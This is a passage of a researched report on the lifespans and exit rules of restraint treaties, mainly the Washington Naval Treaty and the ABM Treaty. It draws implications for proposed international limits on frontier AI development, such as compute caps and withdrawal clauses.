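# How long arms control and technology restraint treaties have lasted, and what that implies for agreements on AI

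## What restraint treaties are and how they end

A restraint treaty is an agreement by which states forgo, cap or phase out a weapon, activity or technology that they could otherwise pursue. Restraint treaties overlap only partly with arms control, which the Congressional Research Service's treaty catalogue, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), defines as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. A hotline between two capitals is arms control, but it doesn't limit what either state can build. Restraint treaties also include agreements unrelated to war, such as a ban on refrigerant gases.

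Most of the strong cases come from six agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships of five naval powers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of their ground-launched missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons, the Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful use, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The first three have ended. The most recent strong agreement to end was New START, which capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia and expired in February 2026.

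How long restraint treaties last matters to anyone proposing an international limit on artificial intelligence. Supporters of a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model, for example, mainly want time for safety research, and a cap that lasts ten years gives them far less than one that lasts forty. Expectations about when a cap will end also affect what developers do before then. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a study of how such a cap might be lifted, points out that developers who are confident it won't be renewed can spend its remaining years preparing for a burst of building.

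### Four dates and two lifespans

Governments sign a treaty first, but its main obligations bind them only once it enters into force, usually after enough signatories have ratified it. This can take years or never happen. According to the Congressional Research Service, START I, a 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force only in late 1994, and its 1993 sequel, START II, never did. A government that wants to leave a treaty gives formal notice and remains fully bound until the notice period ends. The treaty then legally ends, or ends for that state.

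News reports tend to use a fifth date, the day a government announces that it will leave. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. But the agreement barred withdrawal in its first three years and then required at least twelve months' notice (Huikuri 2023), so the United States remained a party until November 2020. Counting from the announcement would date the exit more than three years too early.

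A treaty's formal life runs from its entry into force to its legal end. Its effective life is the time during which the main parties kept to its central limits. Either can be longer than the other. SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty on missiles and bombers, never entered into force, so its formal life is zero, yet both governments kept broadly to its limits until 1986. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for more than fifty years, but for a good part of that time the Soviet Union was secretly making the weapons it had renounced. Effective life matters more to anyone proposing restraint, but it is much harder to date, because a government that cheats tries to hide when it started.

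The formal dates of the six are at least easy to fix.

| Treaty | Signature | Entry into force | Notice of exit | Legal end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 6 February 1922 | 17 August 1923 | Japan, 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1 December 1959 | 23 June 1961 | none | in force, late 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | none | in force, late 2026 |
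| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | United States, 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | none | in force, late 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | United States, 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |

The Washington treaty was formally in force for thirteen years and four months, the ABM Treaty for twenty-nine years and eight months, and the INF Treaty for thirty-one years and two months. Counting from signature instead would add a year and a half to the Washington treaty but little to the two missile treaties.

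### How a treaty stops

Some treaties set their own end date. New START had a term of ten years with the option of one extension of up to five, and the parties used all fifteen. Such limits are common. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, a legal survey of exit rules, reports a study of 146 randomly chosen treaties, two-thirds of which had a finite duration. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a 2016 book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, puts the share at over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. The six restraint treaties are unusual in that five have no end date and the sixth, the Washington treaty, had only a minimum term.

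A state can end its own membership of a treaty even if the treaty has no end date. This is called withdrawal, or denunciation. Withdrawal ends a treaty between two parties, but a treaty with many parties normally continues among the rest. Withdrawals are uncommon but not extremely rare. Helfer counted 1,546 of them from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. They came from only 191 of those agreements, so a few treaties lost several members while the great majority lost none.

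When one treaty replaces another, the restraints in the old treaty often continue under the new one. New START superseded the 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty when it entered into force in 2011, and limits on deployed warheads continued. Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty ends when all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject, if they intend the later one to govern or if the two are too incompatible to apply together. Helfer describes exits tied to a successor treaty as cooperative, because they update a state's obligations without lowering its overall commitment. Counting every replaced treaty as a failure when measuring lifespans will therefore make restraint look more fragile than it is.

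A party may also end a treaty because another party has broken it. Or the parties may stop treating it as binding without formally ending it. The Vienna Convention's list of ways a treaty can end is meant to be exhaustive and does not include disuse, but Helfer acknowledges that treaties do end this way in practice. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, came close to ending through disuse. Russia stopped carrying it out in December 2007 but remained a party until it completed its formal withdrawal in November 2023, nearly sixteen years later.

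### The law of exit

The 1969 Vienna Convention supplies rules for whatever negotiators leave out of a treaty. It took effect in 1980 and does not cover earlier treaties, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. So of the six treaties, it strictly applies only to the Montreal Protocol, and only between states that have joined both. In all other cases, its articles matter as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. Scholars dispute how many of the exit rules count as customary law.

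Article 54 covers the simplest case, in which a treaty ends or a party leaves either as the treaty itself provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Every exit in the table used the treaty's own provisions.

Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on termination or withdrawal. Parties are presumed to have no right to leave such a treaty unless they intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and even then a party must give twelve months' notice before leaving. The drafters disagreed about what a treaty's nature might imply. Humphrey Waldock, who reported on the question to the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, proposed a list of treaties that should continue indefinitely, including disarmament treaties and treaties setting up a special regime for a particular area. The list divided the Commission, and according to Helfer, the vague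 wording of Article 56 was the resulting compromise. On Waldock's view, no party may lawfully quit a disarmament treaty alone if it has no exit clause, which gave cautious governments a good reason to include one.

A treaty with no exit clause is generally presumed not to allow withdrawal. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause, and both the UN Human Rights Committee and the Secretary-General rejected the attempt. Three years later, North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant.

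Article 60 lets parties terminate or suspend a treaty over a breach only if the breach is material, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured state may then terminate or suspend. In a treaty with more parties, termination requires the unanimous agreement of all except the violator. A single state may suspend its own performance towards the violator if the breach specially affects it. It may suspend more widely if the breach radically changes the position of every party. This last rule suits disarmament treaties, because if one state rearms, the others can no longer safely keep their promise. A breach doesn't end a treaty unless another party acts on it, and the other parties may prefer a damaged treaty to none, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States suspended its obligations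 under the INF Treaty in response to Russian violations, but it left the treaty by using the withdrawal clause.

That leaves Article 62, which bars a party from leaving a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, with a narrow exception. A party may invoke such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they have yet to perform. The International Court of Justice read this strictly in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a dam project that it owed under a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia, and the court rejected its argument that the political upheaval of 1989 and new environmental knowledge had fundamentally changed the circumstances.

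Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet the test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. This seems doubtful, because the same paper recommends a withdrawal clause largely because of that danger, and drafters who included such a clause would have foreseen the danger.

### The exit clauses of the six treaties

So the withdrawal clause that negotiators write matters far more than the default rules. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) found such clauses in 60 percent of 142 agreements, most of them bilateral, drawn at random from the UN's treaty register. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found them in nearly 90 percent, and *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports 70 percent for another sample. Only 13 agreements in that last sample, around 6 percent, had no withdrawal clause,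 no escape clause (permission to suspend an obligation for a while) and no end date. Withdrawal clauses are less common in security agreements, and more than half of those in the *Exit, No Exit* sample had none.

A treaty that has a withdrawal clause nearly always requires notice, most often twelve or six months. Finke places a notice period of four months at the 28th percentile of the 86 periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so roughly seven in ten of those agreements require at least four months' notice.

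The Washington treaty had one of the longer notice periods. Article XXIII kept it in force until 31 December 1936, and beyond that date until two years after any one power gave notice. A power did not have to give reasons, but its notice ended the treaty for all five powers, so this multilateral agreement was as fragile as a bilateral one. Article XXI provided for conferences but gave no right to leave. A power could call one if changed circumstances had harmed its naval security, and another was to be held after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments.

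The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, but a party could withdraw by giving six months' notice and stating its reasons. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no end date. It requires only three months' notice, less than most of the sampled agreements, and the notice must go to the UN Security Council as well as the other parties. A party to the Montreal Protocol may withdraw without giving reasons, on one year's notice, starting four years after it took on the first controls.

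The Antarctic Treaty is the hardest to leave because it has no general right of withdrawal. Since 1991, any state with decision-making status has been able to call a review conference. If an amendment approved there has not entered into force within two years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. A party also drops out if it fails to ratify an amendment that all the decision-making states have agreed on. Otherwise, a state that wanted to leave would have to argue from Article 56, and Waldock's list of treaties with no implied right of withdrawal includes those that, like this one, set up a special regime for a particular area.

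Three of the six, the ABM, INF and biological weapons treaties, share the supreme-interests clause. The wording goes back to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and became standard with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The NPT version, quoted in Arms Control Law's *ESIL Reflections on NPT Withdrawal (UPDATED)* (2012), lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The party must give three months' notice (Finke incorrectly says six) and state what those events are.

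Most exit clauses in other fields require no reasons at all. This one does, but the words "if it decides" make the departing state the judge of its own case, and no court or committee has to find its explanation convincing. The clause is therefore much easier to meet than Article 62, and a government that can use it has no need of the doctrine of changed circumstances. The consequences of using it are mostly political, since the departing state must put its reasons in writing and its partners have some months to argue, retaliate or prepare.

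When a state withdraws from a treaty, the other parties may refuse to recognize the withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. Finke notes that many parties do not recognize the second withdrawal, and the United States treats North Korea as a party that is violating the treaty.

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments negotiate without knowing the future or each other's intentions, so they join more readily, and promise more, if they can undo a bad bargain. But the possibility that a partner will leave also makes it riskier to disarm. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes the same conflict in nuclear arms control, where negotiators want results that last and legislatures want a way out before they will consent. Those who wanted a way out usually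 prevailed. The ABM, INF and biological weapons treaties all allow a faster exit than the twelve months Article 56 would have required without an exit clause, if it allowed an exit at all.

Draft AI treaties have begun to use the same formula. *Article XV* of a draft published alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides for unlimited duration and repeats the supreme-interests wording, with twelve months' notice. Unlike the six treaties, it also requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment during those twelve months, and the state remains subject to the other parties' "Protective Actions" after it has left. States would keep the right to withdraw but would have little reason to use it. It is unclear whether this would work, because a government that has just declared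 its supreme interests in jeopardy may refuse to give up its chips.

### No clause for success

All these provisions deal with a party that wants to leave. Finke looked for a different kind of provision, one that ends the treaty once its purpose has been achieved. He surveyed START I, the Washington treaty, the NPT, the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the Montreal Protocol with its parent convention. None of them has one. The INF and Antarctic treaties, which he did not cover, have none either.

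Treaty drafters know how to tie a treaty's end to a particular event, which Helfer lists among the common forms of termination clause in treaties generally. The gap more likely exists because most restraints of this kind have no natural point of completion. The two sides had destroyed the missiles covered by the INF Treaty within three years of its entry into force, but the treaty remained worth having because it forbade them to build new ones. Likewise, a ban on germ weapons is as useful after fifty years as it was at the start.

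Many proposals for AI differ because their supporters expect to relax the limit once developers can build more powerful systems safely. These treaties offer no model for that, and Finke leaves the conditions for a later body to propose. The Washington, ABM and INF treaties ended because a party wanted to be free of them, and New START ended because its term ran out with no successor in place, so their end dates in the table do not mark a point at which the danger had passed.

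## The Washington Naval Treaty: ended by a dissatisfied power, 1922–1936

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan had the world's three largest navies, and each would have struggled to pay for the ships it wanted. The United States had set out in 1916 to match the Royal Navy and was now talking of surpassing it. Japan planned an "eight-eight" fleet of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, which were faster and more thinly armoured. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) reports that Japan's naval budget grew nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921. Britain would once have outbuilt both rivals, but the First World War had left it nearly bankrupt, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing.

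Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by proposing which ships each navy should give up. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) counts sixty-six ships on his list, including four large battleships that Britain had not yet begun to build. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* reported the American share as thirty ships totalling 845,740 tons. The United States had already spent about $330 million on the fifteen that were still under construction.

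### The bargain

The hardest bargaining was over Japan's share. Japan's admirals had calculated that they needed 70 percent of the strength of either rival to win a war in the western Pacific, and Hughes offered 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese government's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60 if it had to. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, consulted the navy's leaders at home. Costlow quotes their answer that 70 percent was mandatory but a successful conference was imperative, because Japan could not outbuild the United States if the talks failed.

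Japan accepted 60 percent in return for a halt to new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. Under Article XIX, the United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan could not strengthen Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups. Hawaii and Singapore were outside the frozen area. An American fleet sailing west would therefore have had no well-equipped base near Japan, so Japan's relative strength in its home waters was greater than 60 percent.

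The treaty set tonnage ceilings for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers, and listed by name the capital ships that each power could keep for the time being. The State Department printed the final terms in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

| Power | Capital-ship ceiling (tons) | Carrier ceiling (tons) | Capital ships kept at first |
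|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 22 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |

Histories usually give the capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The last two figures match the rounded totals of 500,000 and 300,000 tons that many accounts use for the three larger navies. Under the treaty's actual limits, both figures would be 1.67.

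No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The powers also agreed not to lay down any capital ships until ten years after the conference opened, except that Britain could build two immediately and France and Italy could start some replacements from 1927. After this building holiday, a power could replace a ship once it was twenty years old. Navies had six months from the treaty's entry into force to disable the ships on the scrapping list and eighteen months to destroy them or convert them to targets.

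The final list differed a little from the one Hughes had read out. He had wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, which its navy had just put into service and its schoolchildren had helped pay for, but Japan kept it. In exchange, the United States completed two battleships that were over 90 percent finished, and Britain got its two new ones. The US Navy turned two of its thirteen other unfinished capital ships into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and gave up the remaining eleven. Japan also converted two of its hulls into carriers. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) gives a total of more than 1.6 million tons scrapped by the five powers, though it is a set of slides and so a weak source for that figure. Hughes's opening proposal came to nearly 1.9 million tons for three of them.

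### Competition moves to cruisers

Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships in proportion to battleships. Britain refused because it believed it needed seventy cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. France blocked a British attempt to ban submarines. So the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It only barred warships other than capital ships and carriers from exceeding 10,000 tons or mounting guns above 8 inches.

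Those limits matched the largest cruisers Britain already had, the Hawkins class, and every major navy soon began to build "treaty cruisers" close to both limits. Costlow cites Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, who found that Japan's treaty cruisers were faster and more heavily gunned than the American ones and that Japan meant them as substitutes for battleships. Stephen Roskill, a historian of British naval policy, concluded that the conference had made cruisers substantially larger and better armed.

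President Coolidge called a second conference, at Geneva in 1927, to close the gap. France and Italy declined to negotiate, and the other three powers could not agree. Britain wanted many small cruisers with 6-inch guns for its long trade routes. The United States wanted fewer, larger ones with 8-inch guns, partly because it had few bases in the Pacific, a problem that Article XIX had made permanent. The talks broke down after about six weeks, and in 1929 Congress authorized fifteen more large cruisers.

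The London conference of 1930 succeeded by dividing cruisers according to their guns. The United States could have 180,000 tons of cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400. Japan was allowed about 70 percent of the American tonnage in cruisers with smaller guns and in destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Article 1 of the agreement, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits.

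Capping the ships that the Washington conference had left unlimited took eight years, and by then each navy had a new cruiser fleet to defend in the negotiations. The navies did compete in cruisers, but on a smaller scale than they had in battleships. A treaty cruiser had less than a third of the tonnage permitted for a battleship, and no navy built enough cruisers to make up for the battleships it had given up.

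### How Japan left

Resistance in the Japanese navy began before the treaty was signed. Costlow recounts that on the day Tokyo accepted the 60 percent ratio, Katō Kanji, the delegation's senior naval expert, shouted in tears that war with America had started. Katō Tomosaburō (no relation) instead told colleagues that Japan was so much weaker than Britain and the United States that it gained from holding them to a fixed ratio. The navy split along these lines into a fleet faction and a treaty faction, and the treaty faction lost its strongest figure when Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923.

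In 1930 the government of Hamaguchi Osachi signed the London treaty over the objections of Katō Kanji, by then chief of the naval general staff. Opponents accused the government of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. A gunman shot Hamaguchi that November, and he died of the wound the following year. In September 1931 army officers began the conquest of Manchuria without waiting for the cabinet's approval. This undercut the Nine-Power Treaty, a companion agreement of 1922 in which Japan and eight other states had promised to respect China's territory. Naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. Over the next two years the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, forced leading members of the treaty faction into retirement.

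Japan now demanded parity. *No Ratios*, a press report of November 1934, reports that Saito Hiroshi, Japan's ambassador in Washington, called for a "common upper limit" for all navies in place of the ratios. Britain and the United States refused because each had to guard more than one ocean, so equal totals would have left Japan with the strongest fleet in the western Pacific.

Within weeks, on 19 December 1934, Japan's Privy Council resolved to end the treaty (Japan Center for Asian Historical Records, *Resolution of Privy Council, 1, Abolition notification of the Naval arms limitation*, 1934). Ambassador Saito delivered the notice ten days later, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at its minimum term. His covering note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, said that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit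 them as far as possible. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, expressed regret on behalf of the United States but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. *The Times* of London, quoted in *Naval Treaty*, called the event grave even though everyone had foreseen it.

Article XXIII required all the parties to confer within a year of such a notice, and they met in London in December 1935. Japan asked for parity again, failed to get it, and walked out in January 1936. The limits still bound Japan until the Washington treaty lapsed on 31 December 1936, and it kept observing some of the formalities. When Britain used an escape clause in the 1930 treaty to keep five old cruisers, Saito informed Washington that Japan would keep one, of 3,120 tons. By the time the Washington treaty lapsed, Britain, France and the United States had signed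 a successor, but it limited only the size and guns of individual ships, not the number each navy could have.

The treaty Japan was leaving favoured it, at least on paper. Naval Gazing puts Japan's economy at 18 percent of the American one, while the treaty allowed Japan 60 percent as much battleship tonnage, a higher ratio than it could have maintained in an open race. Katō Tomosaburō had understood this, and his government thought the terms favourable in 1922. The officers who prevailed in the 1930s either disagreed or cared more about equal rank and a free hand in China. By 1934 the terms seemed intolerable to Japan's government, though the battleship ratio had not changed.

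### Overruns and the lack of inspection

The treaty required each power to tell the others when it laid down and completed a replacement ship, and to report the ship's dimensions and displacement. It provided for no inspectors and gave no one the right to check this information.

The definition of tonnage made cheating easier. The United States wanted long-range ships for the Pacific and did not want their fuel to count towards its tonnage limit, so the powers agreed on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned, armed and supplied but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. No ship sailed in that condition, so a foreign observer could not read the figure directly off the waterline.

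Several navies exceeded the treaty's limits or exploited its loopholes. Naval Gazing considers Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst violators of the tonnage limits. Their designers also put their 6-inch guns on mountings that could take 8-inch guns, which the navy fitted after the limits had lapsed. Italy understated the weight of its ships. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The US Navy justified the excess with a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack, but it recorded both carriers at 33,000 tons.

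These overruns were limited in size. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could conceal an excess of perhaps 30 percent in a ship's weight by reporting a false draught, the depth of the hull below the water, and that anything beyond this became increasingly obvious. A whole battleship was also hard to hide, because it took years to build in a large shipyard. Without inspection, the limits on numbers therefore held much better than the limits on weight. Japan laid down no capital ship in breach of the holiday, so if capital ships were the treaty's central subject, it worked for nearly as long as it was formally in force. If the cruiser limits were central, it broke down several years earlier.

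### The dispute over its success

Those who judge the treaty favourably cite its effect on battleships. The three largest navies stopped a race already under way, destroyed ships they had spent heavily on and, apart from two British ships, laid down no new battleships for fifteen years. Naval Gazing calls the treaty "clearly a good thing for everyone" because it cut spending and kept Britain and the United States from quarrelling over command of the sea. Eric Edelman, a former US under secretary of defense writing for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), is more sceptical of arms control but agrees that the treaty slowed the race in the 1920s.

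Costlow argues that the treaty mostly ratified decisions governments had already made. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years, and it was cutting the navy's budget accordingly. Congress wanted to balance the US budget. Katō Tomosaburō had concluded that Japan could not afford the eight-eight fleet and wanted an opportunity to scrap it.

This is a serious objection to any estimate of the money saved, because savings should be measured against the smaller fleets that the three governments would have paid for without the treaty, and nobody knows how large those would have been. But it would go too far to conclude that the treaty changed nothing. Each government could cut more safely if the other two were bound to cut as well, and a parliament that refuses money one year can grant it the next. Costlow himself also blames the treaty for holding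 back British and American building in the 1930s, which it could hardly have done if it only recorded existing preferences. Congress put off new ships because it expected the next conference to limit them, and the Admiralty found it awkward to ask even for carriers that the treaty allowed.

Edelman puts more weight on politics than on the design of the limits. He points out that the Washington conference tried to settle the powers' rivalry over China as well as limit their fleets, and that the system collapsed in the 1930s under the German and Japanese build-ups. He quotes the historian Robert Kaufman, who concluded that arms limitation fails without a matching political détente. Japan's exit fits this conclusion well, since the naval limits outlasted the settlement over China by only about five years.

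Finke cites the treaty's "relative success" as a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement, provided that no outside state could catch up with the members. But the Washington treaty allowed withdrawal, and Japan withdrew at the first opportunity. The case better supports a guaranteed minimum term, which held Japan to the battleship limits for two years after it gave notice.

### Building after the limits ended

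Some critics of restraint expect a rebound, in which states build faster after a limit ends than they would have without one, cancelling part of the delay. Shipbuilding in 1937 looked a little like this. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January, the first day it could. In November, Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

After the treaty ended, the American, British and Japanese navies did not return to the building pace it had interrupted, even in wartime. The United States completed ten battleships between 1941 and 1944, Britain five during the war and Japan two. In 1921 the United States alone had been building fifteen capital ships at once, and Japan had been planning sixteen. The slower pace was partly due to aircraft carriers, which had become more useful and quicker to build. American rearmament also began slowly. A historian quoted by Costlow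 says US naval building did not keep pace with Japan's at any time between 1921 and 1938, and Edelman notes that the United States never built up to the levels the treaty allowed.

The strongest evidence for a rebound comes from the total size of the US fleet. In an online debate about whether a pause in AI development would lead to a burst of progress, one participant used naval tonnage data from 1865 to 2011, which appeared to show a rebound in the American navy, and perhaps in the Italian one, but in no other great power's. On those figures, the US Navy grew from just under 2 million tons in 1940 to more than 11 million in 1945. Another participant noted that the United States built roughly 140 aircraft carriers during the war, most of them small escort carriers.

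A naval-history writer then persuaded the first participant that the series was unreliable. The series mixes warships with auxiliary vessels, and ships in service with ships in reserve. It gives the wrong years for the retirement of the last battleship and the arrival of the first nuclear submarine, and some of its values seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Neither could find a replacement accurate to within a factor of two.

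Better data would not settle whether the rebound theory is right, because the steepest growth came during a world war. The United States would have built a huge fleet to fight Japan whether or not it had signed a treaty in 1922. The theory's defender replied that aircraft kept improving throughout the treaty years, so when building resumed, each new carrier was far more powerful than one from the 1920s. That is plausible, but the treaty didn't restrict aircraft, and they would presumably have improved without it.

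Naval Gazing reports that the holiday also did terrible harm to Britain's private battleship industry, which received almost no orders for fifteen years. David Beatty, the admiral who spoke for the Royal Navy at Washington, had argued unsuccessfully for slow, continuous construction instead of a complete stop. Firms that lose their skilled workers and heavy equipment cannot quickly resume building, so a long halt may delay construction even after the legal limit ends.

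The evidence therefore shows building above the earlier trend only in a war that would have produced it anyway. It also shows that the powers rearmed at different speeds. John Maurer, a naval historian whom both Costlow and Edelman cite, argues that Britain and the United States should have treated the end of the treaty as a warning, and that their slow start gave Japanese planners a reason to strike before the two had caught up. The Japanese government reasoned the same way in a September 1941 paper, which Costlow quotes, warning that the US Navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

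## The ABM Treaty: ended by a party that wanted the banned weapon, 1972–2002

The ABM Treaty set the same limits for both parties, unlike the Washington treaty, which ended because one party resented its smaller share. The ABM Treaty lasted more than twice as long, but it ended when one party decided it wanted the weapon the treaty banned. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them before they land. For most of the treaty's life, neither government had an ABM system worth building on a large scale.

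### Why two rivals agreed not to defend themselves

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on the threat of retaliation. Neither could gain by striking first if the other would still have enough missiles to destroy it in reply. A missile defence weakens the other side's threat, which gives that side a reason to restore it.

Suppose a country counts on 500 warheads surviving a first strike, and its rival builds 200 interceptors that can each stop one. The country needs 200 more warheads to offset them. It will probably build more than that, since it can't know how well the interceptors work and must plan for them working well. By the late 1960s engineers could put several warheads on one missile, which made extra warheads cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them.

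A missile defence can also make a crisis more dangerous. Interceptors that a full attack would overwhelm might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike. The side with the interceptors may be tempted to strike first, and the other side may fire early because it fears this.

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, was the best-known advocate of this reasoning. Late in 1966, his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* reported that the Soviet Union had begun to deploy a defence around Moscow. Before that system was operational, his department had already sped up work on Poseidon, a submarine missile with multiple warheads, partly as a hedge against a full-scale Soviet defence. In January 1967 McNamara told senators that a full American system would cost $40 billion and would fail because the Soviets would offset it, according to *U.S.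 Nuclear Power*, a newspaper report of the testimony in Papers Past.

That June he made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as bemused. He thought defensive weapons saved lives, as most people would, and Soviet leaders took several more years to accept the American argument.

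McNamara's own government didn't fully accept it either. In a September 1967 speech (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967), he warned that a heavy American defence would push the Soviets to build more missiles, then announced a light one against China. Halperin, a political scientist who had worked in McNamara's Pentagon, called the speech the most puzzling event in the decision and looked to domestic politics to explain it.

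The available systems were also poor. Their interceptors were not accurate enough to hit a warhead directly, so they carried nuclear charges, and the explosions could blind the radars the defence relied on. Those radars were few, large and easy to target. President Nixon's version, Safeguard, would have had twelve sites, mainly to protect missile fields. Brookings, a Washington research institute, puts its expected cost at $10.3 billion and notes that the Senate approved the first phase in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie.

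Both the Johnson and Nixon administrations concluded that a defence against a large Soviet attack was infeasible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025). The United States therefore gave up little that it could have built. The Senate approved the treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2.

### What the treaty allowed

Article I forbade either side to deploy a defence of its whole territory or to build a base for one. Each could protect its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a regional defence, according to the official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. A protocol of July 1974, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty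 on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), limited each side to one site. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept a missile field in North Dakota. Each could switch once to the other kind of site.

Several provisions were meant to stop either side from preparing a large defence and then deploying it faster than the other could respond. Large radars take years to build, so the negotiators set detailed limits on them. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could detect an attack but do little to help defend the interior. The treaty banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It also banned them from giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles. Each side checked the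 other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide from them.

The parties used a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to discuss doubts about compliance and consider amendments. According to the US government's commentary, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, in every case the United States raised there, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the concern. This account fits the 1970s better than the 1980s.

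The United States hardly used its allowance. On 1 October 1975, Safeguard's only site became fully operational and the House Appropriations Committee recommended closing it. Its mission formally ended on 10 February 1976, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. One site could protect very little, and the Soviet Union was by then fitting its missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union kept the Moscow system, which Russia still operates.

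The United States closed the only missile defence site the treaty allowed it, so the limit was not holding it back much. The treaty may still have mattered, because a nationwide Soviet defence, which it banned, would probably have revived American demand for one. But the treaty's first decade is weak evidence that an agreement can restrain a state that wants the banned weapon.

### A radar in Siberia and a shield in space

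In mid-1983 American satellites found a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory, so it broke the treaty's rules on location and direction. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The Reagan administration publicly called it a violation and pressed the complaint for years. The Soviet Union let members of Congress visit in September 1987 and stopped construction the next month. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

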